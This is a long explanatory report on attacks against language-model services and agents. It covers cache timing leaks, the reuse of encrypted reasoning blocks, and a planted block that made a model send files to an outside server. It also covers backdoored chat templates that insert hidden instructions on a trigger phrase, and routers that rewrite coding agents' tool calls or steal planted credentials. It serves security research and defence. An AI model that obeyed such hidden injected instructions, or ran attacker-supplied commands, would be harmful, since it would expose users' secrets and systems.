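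Other conditions in the experiments may have made the attack look weaker than it is. McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions, and a long conversation gives an observer more data. They also collected a larger dataset of 121,111 recordings for one model. All the classifiers improved as they received more of it, and a government could collect far more. None of these experiments studied real eavesdroppers, so they don't show how many have tried the attack or how well it worked.

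### Text that another customer left in the cache

A model's answer can also leak information about other people's prompts to someone who watches only their own network traffic. The leak comes from the intermediate results that servers save between requests. In the usual model design, the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 1,900 tokens, the results for those tokens are identical and the server can compute them once and reuse them.

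This saves a lot of work, because many applications put the same long instructions at the start of every prompt. If a server processes 5,000 prompt tokens a second, a 2,000-token prompt takes 0.4 seconds to process before the first word of the answer appears. If the server already holds the results for the first 1,900 tokens, the rest take only 0.02 seconds, and anyone can detect the difference with a program that times the response.

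If one cache serves all customers, a fast reply shows that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. For example, a law firm might start each prompt with a long standard text followed by the client's name. A rival who has obtained the standard text could try a different name after it in each request and see which gets a faster reply. But one extra name would save very little time, and many caches store only large blocks of tokens, so the rival would do better to guess longer passages.

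The guess must also match from the first token, because nothing after the first difference can match the cache. Each attempt enters the cache too, so if the rival repeats a guess to check a doubtful measurement, the second reply will be fast whether or not the firm ever sent that name. The rival has to wait until the server deletes the entry or find a way to test without repeating the guess.

Some services also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question has nearly the same meaning as an old one, so an attacker can learn something even from an inexact guess. According to McDonald and Bar Or's summary of earlier research, Xinyao Zheng and colleagues demonstrated timing attacks on both kinds of cache in 2024, in a setting where the attacker and victim shared a server.

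Chenchen Gu, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues tested commercial services for this leak in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent a prompt from one account, so that the service might cache it, then sent a prompt with the same beginning from another account and timed how long the reply took to begin. For comparison, they timed new random prompts, which could not be in any cache. They varied whether the two accounts belonged to the same user, the same organisation or strangers to find out how widely each provider shared its cache.

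The test compares the two sets of times as a whole. If *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) is the share of possibly cached prompts that receive a reply within time *t*, and *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) the same share for new prompts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them:

*D* = max<sub>*t*</sub> |*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) − *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)|

For example, if 90% of the possibly cached prompts but only 10% of the new ones receive a reply within 0.3 seconds, *D* is at least 0.8. The researchers counted a result as evidence of caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. The test may still miss a shared cache, since the time saved may be too small to measure or the two requests may reach different servers.

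Gu and colleagues found caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared a cache between unrelated users for at least one model. The timings also showed that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. OpenAI had not published this, but without this design the cache could not reuse work on the shared beginning of two prompts. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between users.

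The tests date from late 2024, so they are weak evidence of which services share caches today. Attackers may no longer need to measure response times, though. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the number of cached tokens among the data that APIs in the style of OpenAI's and Anthropic's return with each answer. Customers need this number to check their bills, and it is harmless if each customer has a separate cache. If a provider shared a cache between unrelated customers, the number would reveal a match between their prompts without the noise of timing measurements.

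Separate caches give less protection behind a router, which forwards many customers' requests under its own accounts. These customers may share a cache unless the router marks them as separate users and the provider supports this.

### Encrypted reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers usually hide this reasoning, mainly because competitors could use it for distillation (training one model on another's output). But the model may need the reasoning again for the next request in the conversation, and storing it for every user would be costly. Providers therefore send it to the client as an encrypted block, which the client returns with the next request.

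In the developer's case, such blocks pass through the router and the gateway and end up in the session file on her laptop, and nobody on that route has the key. The encryption also includes a check value that lets the provider reject a block if anyone has changed it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green examined these blocks over a weekend and reported in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026) that clients could return them in a different order or in a different session. In early July, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues ran tests on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). They found that a customer could submit a block that another customer had received, and in many cases could also submit it to a different model from the same provider.

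The provider decrypted any genuine block for whoever sent it, so the reasoning could be exposed without breaking the encryption. A model must read earlier reasoning to continue from it, and some of the cheaper models could be made to repeat what they read. Anyone with an ordinary account and someone else's block could therefore obtain a close copy of the reasoning. The check value proved that the provider had made the block, but it did not tie the block to a conversation, an account or a model. The signed response described earlier avoids this mistake because its signature covers the request and a fresh random value as well as the answer.

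Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare with their copies, so they compared the length of each copy with the number of reasoning tokens that the provider reports for billing. Across 120 programming problems, the length closely followed this number for most inputs. This is good evidence that the copies were roughly complete, but they could still contain wrong words.

### Secrets in published transcripts

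Developers often publish transcripts of their agents' sessions, for research or to show how they built something. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these transcripts from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They recovered text from 315,320 reasoning blocks in the transcripts and used a language model to search it for private information.

It found some in 1,028 blocks (0.3%), spread across 328 transcripts (4.9%). The share of transcripts is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish one. Sessions by real users contained 62 different API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, seven private keys and 30 personal email addresses, along with names and postal addresses. Much of the other personal information came from benchmark tests with invented people.

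A request to remove secrets was a common cause. If the developer asks her agent to clean up the session before she shares it, the model may list the cloud key in its hidden reasoning as something to delete. The visible text is clean, but the encrypted block still contains the key. Neither she nor software that searches for secrets can read the block to check it.

But most of what the researchers found was already visible. Of 704 items from real users' sessions, 640 appeared at least partly in the readable part of the transcript. The flaw revealed the other 64, adding 10% to what these users had already exposed. The overlap does make the method more credible, since a model that sees only an encrypted block could hardly guess a random key that also appears in the conversation.

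These transcripts come only from people who chose to publish them and who presumably tried to avoid exposing secrets. Panfilov and colleagues expect private session files and company logs to contain more secrets, but an attacker would first have to obtain those files or logs. A router's operator already has the blocks and, before the fixes, could have recovered the hidden reasoning in addition to the text it normally reads.

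The same flaw also allowed tampering. Panfilov and colleagues placed a block with a hostile instruction in the record of a long research session. When they resumed the session, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and sent a file to an outside server after every change. The attack works like a prompt injection, except that the instruction is hidden from both the user and any filter that checks visible text. It requires the victim to continue a session that someone else has prepared, which people sometimes do to avoid repeating expensive work.

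### How the providers responded

Green had reported the reuse of blocks in May, and by his account the providers did not accept that it had security implications. But they all acknowledged the later report, and Panfilov and colleagues could not repeat the attacks afterwards. Google and OpenAI did not comment publicly, according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*, an Italian news report. An Anthropic spokesman told reporters that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys or personal data from the company's systems. This is compatible with the findings, since the personal data came from transcripts that users had published. Panfilov maintained that some reasoning could still be extracted.

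Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a later change to how the company handles the blocks. On four recent models, Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the service reads a block only if it comes from the account that created it or a linked account. Otherwise, the service drops the block and answers without it. This directly addresses the exposure of secrets in shared transcripts. The list does not include Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

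Anthropic also checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a block are the same as when the model generated it. The check applies to all accounts on Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Honest developers whose programs shorten old messages to save space now get an error unless they let the service discard the affected blocks.

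The main purpose of this check is to prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it calls the evidence early, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure. The estimate covers Anthropic's loss of its own reasoning text, and the reduction does not help a user whose password is in a published block.

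Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the reasoning on their own servers and give the client only a random reference number. Published transcripts would then contain nothing to decrypt. However, the provider would have to store more user data, which conflicts with a promise of zero data retention. Deleting the reasoning after each answer would avoid both problems, but the model would lose some memory of what it was doing.

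As long as the client holds the reasoning blocks, a model still has to read them, and somebody may find a new way to make it repeat them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise removing all reasoning blocks before publishing a transcript from a session that involved secrets. Tying blocks to accounts also doesn't fully protect people who use a commercial router. Their blocks are created under the router's account, so the provider's check alone doesn't stop another of the router's customers from submitting them.

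## Experiments with altered chat templates and model files

An attacker can also tamper with conversations by publishing an altered model file that others then run, which doesn't require being on the route between the user and the model. This works with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Many inference providers run these models, as do people who want to keep their prompts on their own computers.

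### What comes with the weights

Weights alone aren't enough for a conversation, so a published model also includes a tokeniser's vocabulary, a chat template and decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. It often includes a default system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", and some models include their own loading code. Anyone who edits the default system prompt changes every conversation in which the application doesn't supply its own. Altered decoding settings can make answers erratic, and loading code can do anything that the user running it has permission to do.

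GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, packs the weights, vocabulary and chat template into a single file. Model makers usually publish only the full-precision weights, so volunteers convert them and round the numbers to save memory. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reports that rounding can make a model 50 to 75% smaller. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face as of April 2026. People who download these files often have to trust a stranger's copy, and may have little to judge it by except the number of earlier downloads.

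### How a template can add an instruction

Suppose an application sends a model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and the user's question "Who wrote 1984? Please answer precisely." For each message, the chat template writes a marker that opens the turn, the name of the role (system or user), the message and a marker that closes the turn. It then opens a turn for the model, which continues the text from there.

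Templates also have to format tool definitions, images and earlier reasoning, so most are programs with loops and conditions. The one shipped with Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines, according to NobodyWho, which makes software for running models locally.

Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*. Fogel and colleagues built altered templates *T*′ that look for a trigger phrase *τ* and, if they find it, put a hidden instruction *π* in front:

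*T*′(*m*) = *π* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains *τ*

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise

In one experiment, *τ* was "please answer precisely" and *π* was an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B who wrote *1984*, it named Aldous Huxley. The application's record of such a conversation would contain only the two original messages.

The weights are identical in both versions, so a hash of the weights doesn't detect the change. A hash of the whole file would differ, but users can detect this only if they have the correct hash from a trustworthy source. If a provider runs the model, a signed response wouldn't reveal the change either, because the signature doesn't rule out hidden instructions.

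### The first demonstration

Fogel, of the security company Pillar Security, published the attack in July 2025 with a single example. An altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered ordinary questions normally but inserted a malicious script when someone asked for a web page. Fogel also found that Hugging Face displayed only the template of the first file in a repository. An attacker could therefore put a clean file first and alter the others, and a user who read the template on the website would see nothing wrong.

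Pillar had reported this to Hugging Face in June. Hugging Face replied that the issue was how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, loads embedded templates automatically. Its makers replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

### Eighteen models and four engines

Fogel and colleagues then tested 18 models from seven families, with one billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: a clean or altered template, with or without the trigger. With the clean template and no trigger, the models got 89.6% right on average. Either the trigger or the altered template alone made little difference, but together they reduced accuracy to 14.8%.

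The effect varied between models. Llama-3.1-70B answered only 0.2% of the triggered questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly. The score counts any response without the correct answer as a failure, so it doesn't show how many of the errors would fool a reader. The errors quoted in the paper are plausible, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its answer. Averaged over the models, this worked in 91% of answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the page that browsers don't display, and 68% when it was encoded. No model produced the address without the trigger. The 68% is less certain than it looks, because the 18 models' success rates are all multiples of 20%, which would be extremely unlikely if each model had answered 100 independent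 questions.

The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs ("engines") that load and run models. Success rates differed only moderately between engines. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave the attacker's address in 54.5 to 67% of answers, depending on the engine. All four engines run the template before any text reaches the model, so switching engines does not protect against the attack.

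### Leaving the condition to the model

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that adds the same instruction to every conversation and relies on the model to detect the trigger. The instruction told the model to assign a text to a particular category if the text contained the meaningless string "cf". The researchers tested the attack on six open models and five classification tasks.

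Llama-3.1-70B followed the attacker's instruction for 99.6% of film reviews but only 35.6% of product reviews. Mistral-Small put 16.6% of product reviews in the attacker's category, about the share that belonged there anyway. This version of the attack can also reduce accuracy when the trigger is absent. Mistral-Small's accuracy on such text messages fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, although most other results hardly changed. In the design by Fogel and colleagues, the model receives exactly the original text when the trigger is absent, so its responses then can't reveal the attack.

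Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 91 to 100% for three commercial models, including GPT-4o mini. They couldn't alter these models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt. The result shows that the models follow such instructions, but not that an outsider could insert one into a commercial service.

### Agents

Fogel and colleagues gave a browsing agent a copy of Qwen3-14B with an altered chat template and asked it to buy two items in a mock shop. The text of the payment form triggered the altered template. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a coding agent added a malicious script to a web application after the user typed "make it production ready".

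These trials are few, but the researchers also ran 3,868 episodes on two standard collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, clean template | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% |
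| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the attacker's goal was met in at most 0.8% of episodes without the trigger. Qwen3-8B resisted the attack best, but the comparison isn't quite fair because, on AgentDojo, the hidden instruction gave the other two models a tool call to copy, while Qwen3-8B had to work out the call itself. In nearly half of the episodes where the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model focused on the user's task, and in over a quarter it used up its token limit while reasoning.

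One defence, which told the model to ignore injected instructions, reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. The claim in the paper's abstract that the attack bypassed every defence tested is therefore too strong. The other defences made little difference. They mark or separate text from users, documents and tools, whereas the altered template places its instruction where the operator's instructions normally go.

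### Tokenisers and code

An attacker can also change a model's input by altering its tokeniser. For example, swapping the numbers that the vocabulary assigns to "good" and "bad" can make the model treat praise as criticism. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes attacks of this kind, in which the attacker picks trigger words and replaces a public model's tokeniser with one that misrepresents them. The paper's main example is text classification. In a chat, a swap could change the answer as well as the question, because both pass through the same vocabulary.

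Templates can also be used to attack the computer running the engine if the engine doesn't restrict what they do. Patrick Peng reported such a flaw in 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The same kind of flaw appeared in SGLang in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a malicious template could run any code on the server through a function that ranks documents. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the flaw affected versions before 0.5.11.

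The remedy is a sandbox, which stops the template from taking over the server by restricting the operations it can perform. The template can still add a hidden instruction, because templates normally work by joining pieces of text.

The code that loads a model and the model's configuration files carry similar risks. Pluto Security reports a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a model's configuration run code even if the user had not allowed code supplied with the model. A wider review, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), found that many model-sharing platforms and loading programs offer only partial protection.

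### Comparison with backdoors in the weights

An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, but this requires training data, computing power and some skill. The template attack adds fewer than ten lines of text, and Fogel and colleagues say that a researcher with the original file can produce an altered one in under a minute. A template backdoor is also much easier to find and remove, because anyone can read the template and replace it with the publisher's version. A rule hidden in the weights is spread across billions of numbers and can't be read directly. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that safety training often failed to remove backdoors they had deliberately trained into models. A backdoor in the weights also survives a change of template, so an attacker who expects users to check templates may decide it is worth the extra work.

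### Finding an altered template

Hugging Face's scanners detected neither attack. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files and published a screenshot of one completed scan with no warnings, then removed the files. The scanners check for malware and unsafe code, but these templates contain only ordinary text operations.

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 40 of their malicious templates, five times each. It flagged them in 15 of the 200 checks and never flagged a clean template. A newer model might do better, but an instruction to sort certain texts into a certain category doesn't look malicious by itself.

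Comparing a template directly with the publisher's original is more reliable. Fogel and colleagues released a program that extracts two templates and shows every line that differs, though they report no detection rates for it. They consider such comparisons impractical for a whole platform, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. A company that runs three models could read the differences, or have its engine use the publisher's template instead of the one in the model file.

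A user without a trustworthy original can have the engine show the finished prompt and look for text that doesn't belong. None of these studies measured how well this works. It should immediately expose the attack by Wang and colleagues, because their instruction is always present, but it would reveal the conditional version only if the test message contained the trigger. A server could instead record every finished prompt, but that would create another plaintext copy to protect.

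Scanners could also use rules that search templates for the structure of the attack, such as a condition on the user's words followed by an addition to the system prompt. Fogel and colleagues say such rules would have caught the altered files in their evaluation, but an attacker could disguise the condition. The conference programme of OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, describes an open-source scanner that combines such rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates.

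### Signing the package

If the publisher hashed every file in the package and signed the list of hashes, a user could detect any change to the template, tokeniser, settings or weights. Ordinary GGUF files carry no such signature, and none of these experiments tested one.

Rounding the weights during conversion changes their hash and invalidates the publisher's signature. The volunteer who converts the model could sign the new file, but this would show only who made it, not that it is harmless. The publisher could also sign the template separately, since conversion need not change it. The speakers in the OWASP programme have proposed something close to this for CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components. The signed statement would also have to name the model, or an attacker could attach a genuine template from another model. No signature helps if attackers take over the publisher's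 release process, as happened with the LiteLLM software package.

### Use outside the laboratory

All these experiments start with a victim who has already loaded an altered file, so they can't show how often that happens. The best evidence on that comes from *Trust at Inference Time*, by Hodgkinson of the data-analysis company Splunk. He examined the about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face as of January 2026, downloading only the beginning of each file, where the template is. He found no malicious template. Some embedded templates differed from the version on the model's page, but the differences were generally stylistic or for compatibility with a particular engine.

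This is good evidence that crude attacks were not widespread on the largest public platform, but weaker evidence about well-hidden ones. Hodgkinson reduced the collection to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, while Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates three months later. New uploads are unlikely to explain the gap, so he probably grouped similar templates, and a popular template with a few added lines could have gone unnoticed in such a group. The scan also couldn't cover files that attackers had already removed or files in companies' private collections.

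## Tests of API routers on sale

Researchers can test a commercial router as customers, by opening an account, sending it requests and examining the responses.

### Why people use routers

A company that uses models from several providers normally has a separate account, key and bill for each. A router replaces these with a single key. OpenRouter, for example, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu and colleagues. A router can also switch providers when one fails, or pick the cheapest provider for a given model.

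Other customers use routers because they can't buy from the provider directly or don't want to pay its prices. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (2026) explains that people in China often can't reach American models because China blocks them or the provider doesn't sell there. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, describes a large market of "transfer stations" that sell access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. Their customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists.

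Sellers can undercut the official price by using corporate discounts, splitting subscriptions among several users, or opening accounts with stolen credit cards, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Some operators may deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertise. They may also sell the conversations to other companies, which can train models on them. ChinaTalk writes only that the logs "may have become a commodity", but the headline of *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, a Tom's Hardware report on the same investigation, presents the resale as fact. The incentive is clear, but nobody has measured how many operators act on it.

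### Poison Claude

Okta, which makes login software, found more than half a dozen such services advertised on criminal forums and messaging platforms in the summer of 2026. Its main example, Poison Claude, sold access to four of Anthropic's models. A customer paid in cryptocurrency, received a key and changed a setting so that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent its requests to Poison Claude instead of Anthropic.

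The operators described their business openly. Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 in credit, which they could spend on AI models. Poison Claude collected accounts with such credits, sent each request through one of them and charged 5 to 15% of the official price. At those rates, a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, so the operators profit only if an account costs them less than that. Okta thinks they probably got access through fraudulent registrations.

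The operators also accidentally left a status page open, which listed 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar service, Ecomagent, had nearly 970 users, according to The Hacker News. These are small businesses, and Okta believes the Chinese-language market is much larger.

Poison Claude's customers were sending their coding sessions in plaintext to anonymous people whose supply of accounts could disappear at any time. Okta does not claim that Poison Claude altered answers or sold prompts.

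The chain of resellers can be longer than this. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives an example from the study by Liu and colleagues. A developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, the aggregator sends the requests to OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards them to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the first and can't see the others.

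### How Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese resale site) and shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. Most of the 428 came from Chinese-language marketplaces and forums, and most of the free ones ran either sub2api or new-api, both open-source programs.

The blog commentary, which its author rewrote from the paper's full text in October 2026, describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent to it inside an isolated sandbox. They gave the agent randomly selected tasks, some their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public collection of command-line problems. These tasks lead a model to run commands, install packages and edit files, which gives a dishonest router many chances to swap something.

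The agent ran every tool call that came back while the sandbox recorded unexpected network connections, changed files and new processes. A second agent then reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious. A router counted as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. This rule excludes harmless format changes, but probably also subtler tampering, such as a weakened security check in a patch.

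To detect theft, the researchers planted working credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, as canaries in the traffic. AWS activity would show which credential someone had used, and therefore which router had carried it. They also planted the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which anyone with the key could spend.

### What the routers did

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
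|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Injected code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

The two routers in the second row are among the eight in the first. One did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests, so a shorter trial would have found nothing wrong. The other injected code only when the agent ran commands without asking for approval and the project was written in the programming language Rust or Go. This let the operator avoid the users most likely to see a strange command before it ran.

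The thief who emptied the wallet took less than $50. Though small, this theft is stronger evidence of intent than the use of an AWS credential, because someone could in principle have used the credential only to test whether it worked.

Fu and colleagues say the same study found 18 routers that abused credentials. They don't explain the number, but they presumably added the router that emptied the wallet to the 17 that used AWS credentials. The sum is right only if that router wasn't one of the 17. Adding the nine injecting routers to the 18 wouldn't give a reliable count of dishonest routers either, because some may be in both groups.

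The results also can't show who was responsible, though the damage to a router's customer would be the same whoever it was. If a router resells access from another router, either operator could have copied the credential or changed the command. Several free routers may have shared a dishonest supplier, in which case the table counts that supplier's misconduct more than once.

### What the percentages mean

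Overall, nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) injected code. This rate can't be generalized to all routers, because Liu and colleagues searched the cheap and informal end of the market, where they had most reason to expect abuse, and left out company gateways and invitation-only services. Nor does it provide an estimate for a large commercial router such as OpenRouter, which has more customers to lose and an identifiable company behind it. The rate also measures the share of routers rather than requests, and a single popular service could carry more traffic than hundreds of the free ones together.

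The paid sample is too small for a comparison with the free one. Even if it had been random, finding one injecting router among 28 would be compatible with a true share between 0.1% and 18%, at 95% confidence. The absence of credential theft among the paid routers is also weak evidence that they steal credentials less often than free ones. If the rates were the same, a random sample of 28 would still include no router that stole credentials about 30% of the time.

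The sample could easily contain more dishonest routers than the study found. Xie and colleagues point out that an auditor who sends a finite set of probes may see only harmless behaviour from a router that misbehaves only when triggered. Testing more sessions helps if a router misbehaves at random. If it injects code in one session out of 100 on average, a test of 50 sessions would miss it 61% of the time, but a test of 500 sessions would miss it less than 1% of the time. Repeating the same tests won't expose a router whose trigger is something the testers never do. For example, a test that used only Python projects would have missed the Rust-and-Go router.

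A later test of a different part of the market confirmed no cases of injected code. Wu and colleagues chose 20 routers that had an English interface, accepted credit cards or PayPal and required a deposit of no more than $15. They sent requests for code and installation instructions, then screened 3,332 answers for suspicious packages, commands, web addresses and encoded content.

This doesn't contradict the earlier study. If 2.1% of routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would include no such router about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent only single requests with fixed wording and never ran a returned command, so they could have missed a router that attacks only long agent sessions. The two studies selected and tested routers so differently that a pooled rate would be meaningless.

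Wu and colleagues did find that four routers returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The routers may simply have lost the restriction while converting the request to another format, but an agent that relied on the restriction could still have run a command the developer had ruled out.

Five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. An outsider can't tell whether the routers added instructions to the prompt, which would be tampering unless the customer had agreed to it, or inflated the token count. At one of these services, where the researchers could compare the customer's balance before and after the test, the customer had paid for the extra tokens.

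### Honest routers with dishonest suppliers

A well-meaning operator can still pass on tampered answers if it buys access from someone else. Liu and colleagues ran two further studies of how traffic reaches malicious parties.

In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes these as places where people share API access. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session contained several different credentials.

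The people in those sessions probably did not know that their requests used a leaked key. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator had picked up the key, an unrelated person had used it directly, or it had passed through a longer chain. The study shows that leaked keys can expose other people's work, but not how often routers are the reason.

In the second study, Liu and colleagues set up decoy routers, with known security flaws or weak passwords, on 20 domain names and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of the attempts were probably automated scans that target any exposed machine, but somebody later began sending real agent traffic through the decoys.

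That traffic contained about two billion tokens (13 gigabytes of text) and 99 different credentials, and came from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers, but they could have changed the commands in every session. In 401 sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a crude injection would have worked.

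Suppose the developer's commercial router buys spare capacity from a cheap supplier, and the supplier uses a hijacked machine like one of these decoys. Even if the router's operator is honest and has tested its own software carefully, whoever controls the hijacked machine receives the developer's cloud key and can replace the install command. The router would relay the altered command because neither the router nor the agent can identify the original.

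The decoys show that such routes exist, but not how many honest routers depend on them. Whoever first connected a decoy used a machine without permission, so at least one party in the chain acted dishonestly. The study can't show whether the users had paid a service that looked reputable or had knowingly looked for free access.

### Four levels of injection

When a router changes a tool call, the harm depends on whether the agent runs it. Liu and colleagues built their own malicious router and connected it to the agent programs Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenCode. None of them checked whether the response was authentic. In at least 99.6% of cases, the altered tool call arrived in a form the agent could use. The test ended before the command ran, so an approval prompt could still have stopped it.

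In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested how a coding agent behaves after it receives a malicious command. They first recorded sessions, without tampering, in which the agent worked on three real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of programming tasks. They then replayed each session with one malicious tool call inserted at a randomly chosen step. They left everything else the provider had sent unchanged, so they could attribute any change in the agent's behavior to the insertion.

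The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each to run harmful code, introduce bugs, steal private data and tamper with the software supply chain. They tried each call on all three tasks, for 1,200 runs per combination of agent and settings. They also varied how well the router disguised the change.

| Level | What the router delivers | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitution | A malicious tool call in place of the original answer | An action with no explanation |
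| 2. Addition | The original answer with a malicious tool call at the end | One action that the explanation doesn't mention |
| 3. Rewriting | Altered actions and an explanation reworded to fit them | Text and actions agree |
| 4. Regeneration | A new answer, written by a model under the router's control | Text and actions agree, and no passage shows signs of editing |

At the fourth level, the router runs the same model twice for each token, once normally and once with an instruction to include the malicious call. It then blends the two sets of predictions and picks the next token from the result. This requires the model's probabilities, and the router can compute them if it runs an open-weight model itself, but it usually can't get all of them from a closed commercial model.

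Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode at all four levels. The agents blocked none of the 19,200 injected calls, because the researchers had set every agent to run commands without asking, and an agent with that setting runs any valid command it receives. The disguise couldn't make a difference because nobody was reading the explanations.

### The effect of approval settings

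The tests with stricter settings are more informative. Fu and colleagues compared ten configurations across the four agents, and no configuration blocked any of the injected calls.

| Agent | Settings tested | Injected calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Plan, accept edits, auto, bypass permissions | 0% |
| Codex | Auto, full access | 0% |
| Cursor | Auto-review, run everything | 0% |
| OpenCode | Plan, build with all actions allowed | 0% |

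In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent is supposed to read files and propose changes without making any. Fu and colleagues report that Claude Code enforces this through an instruction to the model, which has no effect on a tool call that a router inserts afterwards. A check in the program that executes the commands would also have applied to the injected call.

Some of the other modes ask a model to review risky actions. The request for a review goes through the same router, whose operator could tamper with the verdict. The 0% for these modes might therefore reflect poor judgement by the reviewer or a compromised route to it. The route probably matters to some extent, because reviewers that Fu and colleagues reached directly blocked some of the injected calls.

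The experiment did not test the most obvious safeguard, which is having a person approve each action. Fu and colleagues excluded Claude Code's default mode, which asks for this approval, because they wanted to study automated behaviour. In one run, an agent was investigating a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code, when it received an injected call to download a script from the internet and run it. A developer who read that command might well have refused it, but would be less likely to spot a package name with two letters swapped, especially after approving 30 ordinary commands.

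A developer also can't rely on the outcome of the task to reveal an injection. With first-level injections into Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 percentage points for two DeepSeek models and by 7.3 points for Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. The differences between models may be noise, since the researchers used only three tasks and ran each combination once. But in most runs the injection did not change whether the agent fixed the bug, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have seen a successful repair.

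## Planted secrets traced through inference providers

Liu and colleagues could tell from their planted keys that a router or one of its suppliers had stolen credentials, but not which. Dragos, a security company for industrial systems, later used similar bait on a much larger scale to follow requests past the router to the companies that run the models. HD Moore, who created Metasploit, a widely used program for testing whether systems can be broken into, led the work. From July to November 2026, the team sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

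### One secret for each request

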